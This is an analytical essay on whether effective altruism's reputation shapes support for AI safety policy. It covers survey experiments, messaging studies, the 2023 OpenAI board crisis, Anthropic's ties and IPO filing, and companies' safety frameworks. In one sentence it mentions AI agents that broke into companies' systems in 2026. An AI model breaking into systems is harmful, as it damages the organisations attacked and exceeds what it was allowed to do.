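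Public disputes are a rougher test, and the clearest came in September 2026, when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slowdown. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks told them to go ahead, since the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". He rejected an antitrust waiver, which he said would let them "form a cartel", and an approval process that would replace product liability. His answer changed with the request even though the same people were asking. This fits the interests view well, although Sacks also questioned the independence of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which is an objection to a messenger.

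Hoffman's experience also fits the interests view. When he defended Anthropic, Sacks called him a funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against Trump. An opponent who can't use EA against someone can evidently find another label. SB 53 is harder to explain, because it cost companies little, yet Sacks still blamed Anthropic for a "frenzy". He may have feared that a licensing system would come next. But if every rule that might lead to a costlier one counts as costly, the interests view can explain any resistance. To test it fairly, its supporters have to estimate what a rule would cost each opponent before they look at how that opponent reacts.

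Several findings would count against the view that interests explain the resistance. Officials with nothing to lose might drop a cheap testing programme after learning that effective altruists designed it. Companies might accept a costly rule from a military laboratory after fighting an equally costly one from an EA-funded institute. Opponents who sold their AI investments might keep objecting as strongly as before. The claim that people warn about AI risks because they benefit from doing so can be tested separately, by checking whether they keep warning when they lose money or a job by it. Hinton, for example, gave up his job at Google and continued to give warnings.

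## Whether labels and messengers change what people think

An experiment can separate dislike of an AI rule from dislike of its backers by showing people the same proposal under different backers' names. Psychologists have done this with political parties, and the party named had a very large effect on people's views. The evidence on EA comes mostly from surveys of how many people have heard of the movement and how much they like its vocabulary.

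### How party labels changed views on welfare

In the classic experiment on source cues, *Party over Policy* (2003), Geoffrey Cohen asked liberal and conservative university students what they thought of a welfare proposal. Some read about a generous plan that paid a family with one child about $800 a month, plus $200 for each additional child, for up to eight years. Others read about a harsh plan that paid $250 a month, plus $50 for each additional child, for up to eighteen months. When the description didn't mention the parties, liberals preferred the generous plan and conservatives the harsh one.

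Other students also learned which party in Congress supported the plan. Liberals then favoured either plan if Democrats backed it, and conservatives favoured either plan if Republicans backed it. The generous plan paid more than three times as much for more than five times as long, but this hardly mattered once students knew their party's position. They denied that their party's position had swayed them, but expected party positions to sway other people, especially their opponents.

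In the last of his four studies, Cohen found that the party's position changed what students assumed about the plan's factual qualities and its moral meaning. If the same happens with AI, an official who dislikes EA may sincerely believe that a test is bad, rather than think it is good but distrust the people behind it.

The effect was also stronger than ordinary discounting, because Cohen's students ended up supporting plans that people with their views otherwise opposed.

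However, the EA label probably has a smaller effect. Cohen's students belonged to one political camp and knew the other well, whereas most people have no feelings about EA. The students also learned that one party supported the plan and the other opposed it, so they had two cues favouring the same response. A note that an EA-funded institute proposed a rule provides only one cue, and it affects only readers who recognise the name.

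### What people think of the movement's vocabulary

Rethink Priorities ran three pilot studies, partly funded by Open Philanthropy, of how people respond to the names and descriptions of EA's ideas. In all three, people rated each item on a seven-point scale from "dislike a great deal" to "like a great deal".

One study tested two descriptions of each of eight causes on about 1,400 US adults. For work on AI risk, the moderate description referred to "ensuring that advanced artificial intelligence is safe, through research and regulation", and the more controversial one referred to preventing threats from AI that could lead to human extinction. Each respondent saw one randomly chosen description of each cause and rated a movement that promotes giving resources to that cause.

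People generally liked the controversial descriptions less. The gap was large for factory farming and the welfare of digital minds, but there was no apparent difference for pandemics, even though the controversial description mentioned the possible destruction of humanity. Rethink Priorities suggests that Covid-19 may have made such language seem less alarmist when it concerns disease. If so, the AI agents that broke into companies' systems in 2026 may have made warnings about AI seem less alarmist too.

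The same study bears on the claim that people judge AI safety together with the movement's other commitments. Digital minds and the welfare of invertebrates such as shrimp and insects scored badly under either description, though many respondents were neutral. An opponent who wants to make AI safety unpopular by association would do well to cite these causes. But respondents rated each cause separately, so the results don't show whether someone who dislikes spending money on shrimp also thinks worse of AI safety. Rethink Priorities has proposed testing whole portfolios of causes, which would come much closer to showing this.

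To separate the effect of names from that of ideas, a larger study of about 2,100 US adults showed 690 people only the names of EA-related concepts, 696 only a description of each, and 710 both. The names were "effective altruism", "longtermism", "existential risk reduction", "global catastrophic risk reduction" and several others, including "positive action", a vague phrase used for comparison.

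Most names did worse alone than with a description, mainly because more people were neutral about them, probably because they didn't know what the names meant. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" did fairly well even alone, while "existential security" did poorly. Longtermism was the exception, doing poorly even with a description. Respondents chose it most often as their least favourite item and least often as their favourite.

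This result is awkward for MacAskill, who wanted the word to stand for a moderate view that policymakers would find attractive. Rethink Priorities' description was close to his own definition, but added that the future might be "hundreds or thousands of years away", so a different description might do better. The name also did poorly on its own, which is harder to explain away, although people may simply be wary of words ending in "-ism".

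The remaining study asked about 1,200 UK adults to rate names and descriptions together, and compared broad ideas with particular causes. Rethink Priorities gave these averages when answering a question about the results:

| Item | Average rating out of 7 | Chance that a person rates AI safety higher |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 6.00 | |
| Global catastrophic risk reduction | 5.95 | about 51% |
| Effective giving | 5.65 | 61% |
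| Longtermism | 4.75 | about 78% |

Effective altruism scored about the same as effective giving and as action on climate change. AI safety scored higher than effective altruism, but only by about a third of a point. Longtermism scored lowest, though still above 4, the neutral point on the scale.

Respondents in this study saw several items, so they may have marked one down after reading a more appealing one. In ordinary life, people usually encounter one name at a time. The samples were also too small to detect modest differences reliably, and Rethink Priorities warned against drawing strong conclusions before it had tested more descriptions.

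Still, the results surprised people who had bet on them. Before publishing the results, Rethink Priorities set up six questions about them on Manifold, a prediction market. Traders expected the British public to prefer effective giving to AI safety (72 per cent probability) and effective altruism to global catastrophic risk reduction (67 per cent). They were wrong on both, and on four of the six questions overall. If their probabilities had been accurate, they would have got about four right. Six questions are very few, and Rethink Priorities picked only statistically significant results. But the British respondents liked AI safety better on its own, which is some evidence against the view that it needs a more palatable cause to introduce it.

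### How many people know effective altruism

In a survey by Rethink Priorities' *Pulse* project between July and September 2024, 12 per cent of US adults said they had heard of effective altruism. But 8 per cent said they had heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term the researchers had invented. Some respondents evidently said they had heard of a term because they recognised the words in it.

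The researchers therefore asked those who claimed a basic understanding of EA to explain it. Under a loose standard, they accepted answers that alluded to some of its core ideas. Under a strict one, they required a clear reference to such an idea, or to a person or scandal associated with the movement, and rejected definitions copied from the internet. Between 1 and 2 per cent of adults met the loose standard, and fewer than 1 per cent met the strict one.

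Earlier surveys had the same problem. After FTX collapsed, YouGov reported that 22 per cent of Americans were familiar with EA. In *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?*, researchers replied that this was "exceptionally unlikely to be true", because 19 per cent of people in their own earlier survey had claimed to know EA, but only 2.6 per cent still counted as familiar with it after the most stringent checks. A comment on *How many people have heard of effective altruism?*, which reports that earlier survey, points out that overclaiming matters less when comparing terms. Far fewer people claimed to know effective altruism than evidence-based medicine.

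| Survey | Respondents | Claimed to know EA | After checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, April 2022 | 6,130 | 19% | 2.6% |
| YouGov, after FTX's collapse | 1,000 | 22% | |
| Pulse, July–September 2024 | 4,890 | 12% | 1–2% |
| Pulse, February–April 2025 | about 5,600 | 12% | 1–2% |

Awareness of EA did not rise between the first and second waves of Pulse. The researchers thought even their 2.6 per cent estimate was probably too high, so the lower figures since 2022 don't show that people forgot about EA.

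The movement's best-known thinkers are just as obscure. In the second wave, only 1 to 2 per cent of respondents said they had heard of each of MacAskill and Bostrom, about the same as for an invented person. Only 4 per cent had heard of Open Philanthropy and about 1 per cent of 80,000 Hours, compared with 62 per cent for OpenAI. More had heard of Bankman-Fried (20 per cent) and FTX (16 per cent), but hardly any of them can have connected either with EA, since so few could say what EA was. The fraud damaged the movement among people who already followed it, but most Americans who remember the scandal apparently think of it as a story about cryptocurrency.

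In the second wave, 65 to 70 per cent of people who knew of EA had a positive view of it and 20 to 28 per cent a negative one, depending on how strictly the researchers defined awareness. These percentages rest on only 56 to 112 people (1 to 2 per cent of 5,600 respondents), so a few answers can matter a lot. In the first wave, the nine respondents who alluded to FTX when explaining EA all viewed EA negatively, and they made up more than half of everyone with a negative view. In the second wave, people who knew of both FTX and EA gave EA an average rating of 4.4, compared with 5.6 among those who knew only EA (using the strict standard). This is consistent with the scandal having hurt EA's reputation, though people who follow financial news may differ from others in many ways.

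The researchers then gave a short description of EA to everyone who hadn't heard of it. In the second wave, 57 per cent responded positively, 36 per cent were neutral and 7 per cent responded negatively. People who had come across EA in ordinary life were more likely to like it than those who had just read the description, but also about three or four times as likely to dislike it. Knowing more about EA may lead people to like or dislike it, or people with strong opinions may be the ones who learn about it.

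That description of EA was also positive. It was mainly about evidence and cost-effective charities, and AI came up only at the end, as one example of a risk to the long-term future. Singer quotes an accusation from an internal White House memo that EA was "putting shrimp over families". Someone who first hears of EA in those words will presumably think less of it.

Even the favourable description divided people somewhat by party. In the first wave, 73 per cent of Democrats and 59 per cent of Republicans who read it responded positively. In the second, the figures were 67 per cent and 50 per cent. The overall fall was small, but Republicans had one of the steepest declines. Both waves came before the Trump administration's attacks of 2026.

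The second wave ended about seventeen months before the Department of War's post, so it can't show whether the attacks made EA better known. Singer, citing a newer poll in The Economist of 1 October 2026, writes that EA "enjoys majority support" among people familiar with its tenets. This agrees with both waves of Pulse and suggests that the attacks had not turned most such people against the movement by the time of the poll. But Singer doesn't say how many people are familiar with EA. If the attacks introduced it to millions of people who then disliked it, the majority could shrink later.

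### Whether extinction persuades people

A message can fail because of its content, no matter who delivers it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which warnings about AI would make Americans most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they surveyed 1,063 people about eighteen messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

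The researchers used maximum difference scaling. Each respondent answered fifteen questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Respondents saw each of the 18 messages about three times on average, alongside varying sets of other messages, so the researchers could work out how strongly people preferred one message to another. This method avoids a common problem with ratings, where people may give everything a high score.

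Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, which did consistently well regardless of wording. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had a modest appeal, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Messages about existential risk did worst overall, coming last or second to last in most demographic groups. Even among people aged 18 to 24, they came only fourth of six.

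Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations: people avoid reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage more readily with dangers that resemble something in their own lives. The message test can't distinguish between these explanations. It also can't show that warnings of extinction leave people unmoved, because the least compelling of six themes can still be persuasive and change a few votes. The test does show that a campaigner with time for one message should probably choose jobs or children.

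These results help explain the disagreement about whether the movements are good messengers. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that members of the AI safety community are unusual in being moved by warnings of mortal danger, and so misjudge what will move other people. If so, the problem is their choice of message, and a new name would not fix it. An effective altruist who talked about jobs might do better than a conservative pastor who talked about superintelligence, but the study didn't vary the speaker.

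Public opinion has also moved since. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that about 60 per cent of people in various polls were concerned about losing control of AI, but that there was no strong evidence of growing concern about existential risk. In September 2026, 73 per cent of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the same month, Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reported a Politico poll with broadly similar results.

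Messages about jobs and children might still do best if the message test were repeated, because concern differs from willingness to act. Commenting on the Quinnipiac results, the computer scientist Brian O'Neill noted that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI threatening humanity. But widespread support for independent standards is hard to reconcile with the idea that EA's reputation has turned the general public against AI safety.

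Using AI companies as messengers may not help much. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, in which 42 per cent thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind and 33 per cent thought they did. A company's warning is somewhat persuasive because it seems to go against the company's interests, but listeners who suspect regulatory capture will think it serves them.

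### An experiment on one policy

Cohen kept the policy fixed and varied its source, but the sources were political parties. Rethink Priorities tested EA vocabulary, but asked how much people liked a term or cause. Trippenbach and colleagues varied the message without attributing it to a source. None of these studies shows whether learning that effective altruists proposed a particular AI policy changes people's support for it.

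A suitable experiment would give everyone the same short proposal, such as a requirement that developers run the bioweapons test. Its wording, cost and expected benefits would stay the same. Only one sentence about its origin would change:

- no source;
- a university laboratory with no ties to EA;
- an institute funded by effective altruists;
- an institute funded by "Globally Neutral Advocacy".

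The invented movement serves as a control, because people may distrust any unfamiliar advocacy group. Suppose support is 70 per cent with the university laboratory as the messenger, 62 per cent with the invented movement and 50 per cent with the effective altruists. Eight of the 20 points lost would then come from a general suspicion of advocacy groups, and renaming EA would recover at most the other 12.

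The researchers would need to ask respondents whether they know of EA before showing them the proposal, because the proposal could teach them the name. They could include EA in a longer list of organisations and ask respondents to explain what it is, as Pulse did. After respondents read the proposal, the researchers should ask whether they support it, how serious they think the danger is, and how much money they would spend on it. The question about danger would test Cohen's finding that a label changes what people believe about a proposal. The question about money would measure something closer to the higher degrees of uptake than a statement of support does.

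Another version of the survey could add a sentence describing EA, which would mention bednets to some respondents and shrimp and digital minds to others. If support fell only in the second group, people would be reacting to the movement's other commitments rather than its name.

The choice of respondents matters even more. To detect a fall in support from 70 to 50 per cent with 80 per cent probability, at the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance, an experiment needs about

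(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.2² ≈ 90

people in each of the two groups it compares. If the effect exists only among people who know EA, all 180 of them must know it. At 1 per cent awareness, the researchers would have to screen about 18,000 members of the public to find 180. If 80 per cent of officials know EA, 225 officials would be enough. An ordinary national poll could easily find no effect of the label even if it was very damaging among the people who run AI policy.

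Recruiting 225 officials is harder than buying a place in an online survey, and officials who recognise an experiment's purpose may hide their reactions. Showing each official only one version would help conceal that purpose. Researchers could also test congressional staff, company managers and local politicians separately, since a result from one group may not hold for the others.

### Why the effect may lie with elites

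The harm a label can do also depends on how many people know it. If the label lowers support by a given number of points among people who know it and has no effect on anyone else, overall support falls by that number multiplied by the share of people who know it.

Suppose support for a policy falls by 20 points among people who know EA. If 1 per cent of the public knows EA, national support falls by 0.2 points (0.01 × 20), too small a change for an ordinary poll to detect. If 80 per cent of officials know EA, support among them falls by 16 points (0.8 × 20), which would turn a 60 per cent majority into a 44 per cent minority.

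These figures are invented, and nobody has measured how many officials know of EA. But it is reasonable to assume that far more than 1 per cent of them do. Pulse found greater awareness among people with higher incomes and more education, and especially among those who had attended certain elite universities. Rethink Priorities expected it to be higher still among young people working in Silicon Valley. One per cent of American adults is more than 2.5 million people, enough to include almost everyone in Washington who works on AI. An official who handles AI bills will have met people from EA-funded organisations, and will probably have heard their opponents say who funds them.

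The 20-point loss is more doubtful. Suppose 60 per cent of the people who know EA would support a proposal if it had no label, and that those who like and dislike EA support it equally. The highest share of negative views in Pulse's second wave was 28 per cent. Even if every supporter who dislikes EA turned against the proposal because of the label, and nobody else changed their mind, support would fall by at most 0.28 × 60, or about 17 points. The label might also win over some people who like EA, which would reduce the loss or even turn it into a gain. A 20-point loss would therefore require an audience more hostile to EA than the Americans in that survey who knew it.

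Some officials are clearly more hostile to the movement, including those behind the Department of War's post. In a laboratory where many colleagues are effective altruists, the EA label may do no harm or may even help. An average for "elites" could hide both effects, so it would be a mistake to conclude that ideas labelled EA do badly with all decision-makers.

People rely less on the source of a claim when they can check it themselves, so the label should also have less effect on government experts than on politicians who recognize it but don't know the subject. It probably most affects someone who has heard a lot about EA's donors and has ten minutes to decide on a technical proposal.

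Attacks on the movement can also change the calculation for the public, because they spread the name. At the same 20-point penalty, a quarter of adults would have to know the label for it to reduce national support by 5 points. Far fewer did in 2025, but a long campaign by a president and his party could make a movement much better known, and most people would learn about it from its opponents.

The EA label could also influence voters who never hear of it. In Cohen's experiment, students followed their party without needing to know why it had taken its position. If the link to EA turns Republican leaders against a safety rule, their voters may follow them for reasons that have nothing to do with EA. The timing of the party gap is at least compatible with this. Democrats and Republicans rated AI risk as similarly important in the first wave of Pulse. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits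 from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that in September 2026, 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks very serious. However, the questions were different, and Republicans may have followed their leaders' views on business or China instead. To attribute the gap to EA, researchers would have to show that the label first changed the leaders' views and that the leaders then changed their voters' views.

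## What happened inside AI companies

Employees of the leading AI companies know effective altruism better than people in most other workplaces do. Many have had colleagues, directors or investors from the movement, so both its ties and its label should have large effects there. Companies also provide better evidence than opinion polls, because they publish rules, move money and sometimes postpone products.

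### The week OpenAI fired its chief executive

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive. The board said he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, Crikey reported. It also removed his ally Greg Brockman as chairman, and Brockman resigned. Within five days Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

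OpenAI's board had six members. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* lists three who worked for the company (Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever) and three who didn't (the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, the policy researcher Helen Toner and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora). McCauley and Toner had worked in the EA movement. A comment on the forum thread *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI* said McCauley was also on the board of Effective Ventures UK, one of the movement's main charities. VentureBeat later wrote that all the outside directors had EA connections, but it gave no details about D'Angelo. Fortune (2023) counted "at least two" with such connections.

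The board had six directors, so a majority required four votes. Altman and Brockman are very unlikely to have voted against themselves, so the decision needed the votes of all four others. Toner and McCauley could have blocked it, but they needed both Sutskever and D'Angelo to pass it.

Many people attributed the firing to effective altruism anyway. Three days after Altman was fired, Fortune compared him with Bankman-Fried and noted that both men's companies had a link to effective altruism, though it called OpenAI's case "more complicated". Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, complained in The Information about the directors' "religion" of effective altruism. The essay *Disaster Altruism and the Weekend Revolution at OpenAI* blamed a class of people known as "safetyists", "decels", "doomers" or effective altruists, but conceded that not every director belonged to that class.

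Some evidence supported this reading. Reuters reported that the directors had approached Dario Amodei about replacing Altman and merging OpenAI with Anthropic. The interim chief executive they then chose, Emmett Shear, had links to the rationalist community. The board accused Altman of a lack of candour without giving an example, so outsiders guessed at its motive. A jury had convicted Bankman-Fried two weeks earlier, and EA was in the news.

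More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft. Many of them had money at stake, since a planned sale of employees' shares valued the company at about $86 billion. They would have had that reason to object even if the directors had no ties to EA, so the revolt is weak evidence that employees opposed the board because of those ties.

### What the directors said later

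OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the episode. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary that attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about product safety or the pace of development. Altman was running the company again by then, so later sworn testimony is more useful.

Much of that testimony came in the spring of 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's turn towards profit went to trial. Robertson and Lopatto (2026) reported that Toner said the firing began with Sutskever, who came to her with serious concerns about Altman. She described a "pattern of behavior", including problems with "honesty and candor", rather than a single decisive act. She said she had learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter and wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little.

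Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Altman told the court that there had been misunderstandings and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). The judge dismissed Musk's claims (KTVU, *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*), but the case was about OpenAI's promises to remain a charity, so the verdict didn't settle whether the board had been right to fire Altman.

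Safety was part of the dispute. McCauley testified to growing doubts about whether the non-profit board really oversaw the business, at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher" (The Mendocino Voice (2026)). Altman had also clashed with Toner over a policy paper she co-wrote, which compared the release of ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot, Claude. According to Futurism, he then raised the question of removing her from the board.

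Effective altruists disagree about what this evidence means. In the comments on *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, one reader argued that lying to a board is enough to justify dismissal, and that D'Angelo's vote is strong evidence that there were reasons unrelated to EA. Matrice Jacobine replied that nearly all the alleged misconduct concerned safety procedures, and that both camps were treating the conflict as a referendum on EA and AI safety by the time Murati and Sutskever switched sides. Neel Nanda answered that even a director with no special interest in safety should fire someone for such misconduct.

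Nanda's argument is stronger. The directors' legal duty was to a non-profit whose mission was to make AGI benefit humanity, and they could hardly fulfil that duty if they learned about major products from Twitter. Two directors with no clear ties to EA reached the same conclusion as the two who had them. McCauley's remark about the stakes does suggest that beliefs about AI made the problem seem more urgent to her, so EA may have influenced when the board acted without being the reason it acted. Jacobine is probably right about how people saw the conflict, and that perception lasted beyond that week. More than a year after the firing, the reader who pointed to D'Angelo's vote wrote that many people in the technology industry wrongly believed the directors had acted for EA reasons.

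Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. In the forum thread *Sam Altman returning as OpenAI CEO in principle*, a reader objected to the summary "EAs are out", arguing that the board needed someone who could resist the pressure for profit, whether or not that person was an effective altruist. OpenAI's next steps partly support this. On 18 December 2023, it published its first frontier safety framework, which gave the new board the power to reverse management's decisions about releases. But in May 2024 it disbanded its "superalignment" team, to which it had promised a fifth of its computing power. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Sutskever, complained on leaving that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. Losing its EA directors evidently didn't stop OpenAI from writing safety ideas into policy. Their departure may have made it easier to cut money and staff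 for safety work, although Sutskever's quarrel with Altman could also explain those cuts.

### Anthropic's ties and its leaders' denials

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders didn't take safety seriously enough and couldn't be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some former employees also mentioned personal conflict between Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community, many of them effective altruists, and the company had a safety team before it had a product.

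Several of Anthropic's founders and early employees also had personal links to EA. Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, and the philosopher Amanda Askell, who helps to shape Claude's character, was the 67th, according to *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*. When that post appeared, the members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust were a former managing director of GiveWell, the head of a charity that GiveWell has long supported, and Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism. The first two came from global health, so the trust's membership is stronger evidence of ties to EA's network than of longtermism.

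Anthropic's early money had similar origins. Jaan Tallinn led the first funding round, which raised $124 million, and Bankman-Fried led the second, which raised $580 million. FTX held roughly 8 per cent of the company, which its bankruptcy estate sold in 2024 (Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion in all (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), so the first two rounds supplied only about 0.5 per cent of the total. But they probably had a disproportionate influence, because they came when the founders were choosing the company's structure and staff.

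Charitable giving was part of the culture at Anthropic. Ivan Vendrov, who joined in 2022, remembers a recruiter asking whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity and adding that all the co-founders had made the pledge (Vendrov (2026), in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*). He wrote this account from memory and changed some personal details. Such pledges are close to what effective altruists recommend, but rich people outside the movement make them too.

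In 2025 Wired asked Anthropic's leaders about effective altruism. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, said she was not an expert on it, didn't "identify with that terminology" and had the impression that it was "a bit of an outdated term". Askell had met effective altruists at the company, but said EA was "not a theme of the organization". *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei has also insisted in interviews that he is not a member of the movement.

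Some of these claims are easier to defend than others. Only Daniela Amodei can say whether she identifies with EA, and signing a pledge in one's twenties doesn't make anyone a member for life. She says her brother was a fan of GiveWell in about 2007 or 2008, before the movement had a name, so he may have cared about effective charity but never thought of himself as part of a movement. Her suggestion that the term was outdated is harder to defend, because the Centre for Effective Altruism was still running conferences and its chief executive was one of Anthropic's trustees. Whether Askell's statement is accurate depends on what counts as a "theme". An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist commented on the forum that the company is "vastly more EA-flavored" than almost any other large company but vastly less so than real EA organisations. The employee found the Wired quotations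 misleading in isolation, but added that a journalist looking for damning remarks can make almost anyone look bad.

Many people close to EA avoid the label without having anything to hide. In an interview published by TMTPost as *AI安全背后的哲学思想，有效利他主义如何影响硅谷？* (roughly, "The philosophy behind AI safety"), the technology journalist Afra said that several of her friends think in very EA ways but don't consider themselves members. Anthropic's leaders may also have ordinary reasons to keep their distance from EA, since some of the company's fiercest opponents are effective altruists or people who share their worries. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety in September 2026, spoke at a protest outside its offices on the day its shares began trading.

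Anthropic can fairly be described as a company that grew out of EA's network and still employs many people from it, but isn't an EA organisation. Its leaders could have said so and lost little. Their denials didn't protect them from the label. A memo by an outside adviser to Trump, which circulated in the White House in September 2026, placed Dario Amodei among EA's founders. Without the denials, the attacks might have come sooner, but they probably wouldn't have been much more personal.

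### What Anthropic told its investors

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States has to tell buyers about the risks. Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026, and its lawyers had a strong reason to include any risk that could lead to a lawsuit if left out.

Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that its "public positions, stated values, policy advocacy" and its executives' statements had attracted criticism from powerful politicians and might continue to do so (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). It listed possible consequences, including investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts or visa decisions, and said it expected to continue its advocacy. This is good evidence that Anthropic considers the political backlash to its safety views serious enough to matter to shareholders,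 but it doesn't show how much of that backlash comes from the EA label.

Anthropic's most expensive fight suggests that the effective altruism label only partly explains why the company sets safety limits and why officials object to them. In February 2026, Trump directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to permit every lawful military use of its models, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated it a supply-chain risk (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic gave up business to keep limits on how its models are used, which is a very strong form of uptake. But people have objected to surveillance and autonomous weapons for reasons unrelated to future generations, and the Pentagon would presumably have resented the refusal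 from any supplier.

In its IPO filing, Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the risk section is 69,800 words long, about four and a half times the length of the one in Meta's filing. Mowshowitz thought that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated the alignment of its models as a fairly ordinary engineering matter and tried to sound as much like a normal company as possible. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a long risk section can still include very little about existential risk.

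Anthropic's governance bears on the complaint that a small group has too much power. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on the prospectus cover that the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the directors, and that the seven founders together hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. The filing describes the trustees as experts in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together, and he considers it a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The objection to this concentration of power applies whether or not the founders call themselves effective altruists.

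### Which companies published frameworks first

The frontier safety frameworks offer the best comparison between companies, because we can check whether each developer has published one. Anthropic published the first, its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023. It set out levels of danger modelled on the rules for laboratories that handle pathogens, and committed the company to pausing training if its safeguards fell behind its models. Anthropic had worked on the idea with evaluators at the research centre that Paul Christiano founded, so the framework's links to the movements are very direct.

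The ratings of ties in this table are rough judgements based on each developer's founders, funders, directors and safety staff.

| Developer | Ties to the movements | First framework | Main justification | Known delay or limit on safety grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Strong | September 2023 | Catastrophic risks | Kept the first Claude for research in 2022; limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026 |
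| OpenAI | Moderate | December 2023 | Catastrophic risks | Postponed an open-weight model in July 2025 for more safety tests |
| Google DeepMind | Moderate | May 2024 | Severe harm from future abilities | Google kept its LaMDA chatbot from general release before 2023 |
| Meta | Weak | February 2025 | Catastrophic outcomes, weighed against the benefits of open models | Withheld its Voicebox speech generator in 2023 |
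| Microsoft | Weak | February 2025 | National security and public safety | Postponed its Recall feature in June 2024 over security |
| Amazon | Weak, though it invests heavily in Anthropic | February 2025 | Severe risks to the public | None known |
| xAI | Weak | February 2025 (draft) | Malicious use and loss of control | None known |
| Zhipu AI | None known | None by February 2025 | | None known |
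| DeepSeek | None known | None by February 2025 | | None known |

Of the seven American and British developers, the three with the closest ties to the movements published first. If the order had been random, the chance of this would have been 1 in 35. This fits the view that the movements brought safety ideas into companies.

Other factors could also explain this order. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had some of the strongest models in 2023, and a developer near the frontier has more reason to plan for dangerous abilities than one that is catching up. Governments were also pressing companies to act. In July 2023 seven companies, including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, promised the White House that they would test their models before release, and before its AI summit in November the British government asked developers to publish their safety policies.

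The strongest outside influence came at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published theirs in the weeks before the Paris summit or during it. The deadline is a much simpler explanation than a sudden growth of interest in existential risk. Google DeepMind published its framework a few days before the Seoul summit, so it may have been preparing for the event. If so, only Anthropic and OpenAI were clear early movers.

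But the deadline doesn't explain where the idea came from. The Seoul signatories agreed to define intolerable levels of risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risk below those levels. These commitments closely resemble what Anthropic had published eight months earlier. Most likely, people from the movements worked out the practice, one or two companies close to them adopted it, and governments then spread it to companies with no such ties. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, also signed in Seoul, although it missed the deadline, and its decision to sign is hard to attribute to the movements' influence.

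SB 53 made such publication compulsory from January 2026, so a new framework no longer shows that anyone at the company believes in it.

The last column of the table is evidence against a simple link between ties and the highest degree of uptake. Microsoft postponed Recall, which took frequent pictures of a user's screen, because security researchers showed that thieves could read them. Meta withheld Voicebox because people could have used it to imitate voices. Neither decision had anything to do with extinction or required a framework. Anthropic also had no framework when it first delayed a release, keeping Claude for safety research while OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anthropic gave up a chance to be first in the market, and it is hard to imagine a company without the beliefs of Anthropic's founders doing the same. The list is certainly incomplete, because companies rarely announce cancellations.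 A large company with hundreds of products also has more to postpone.

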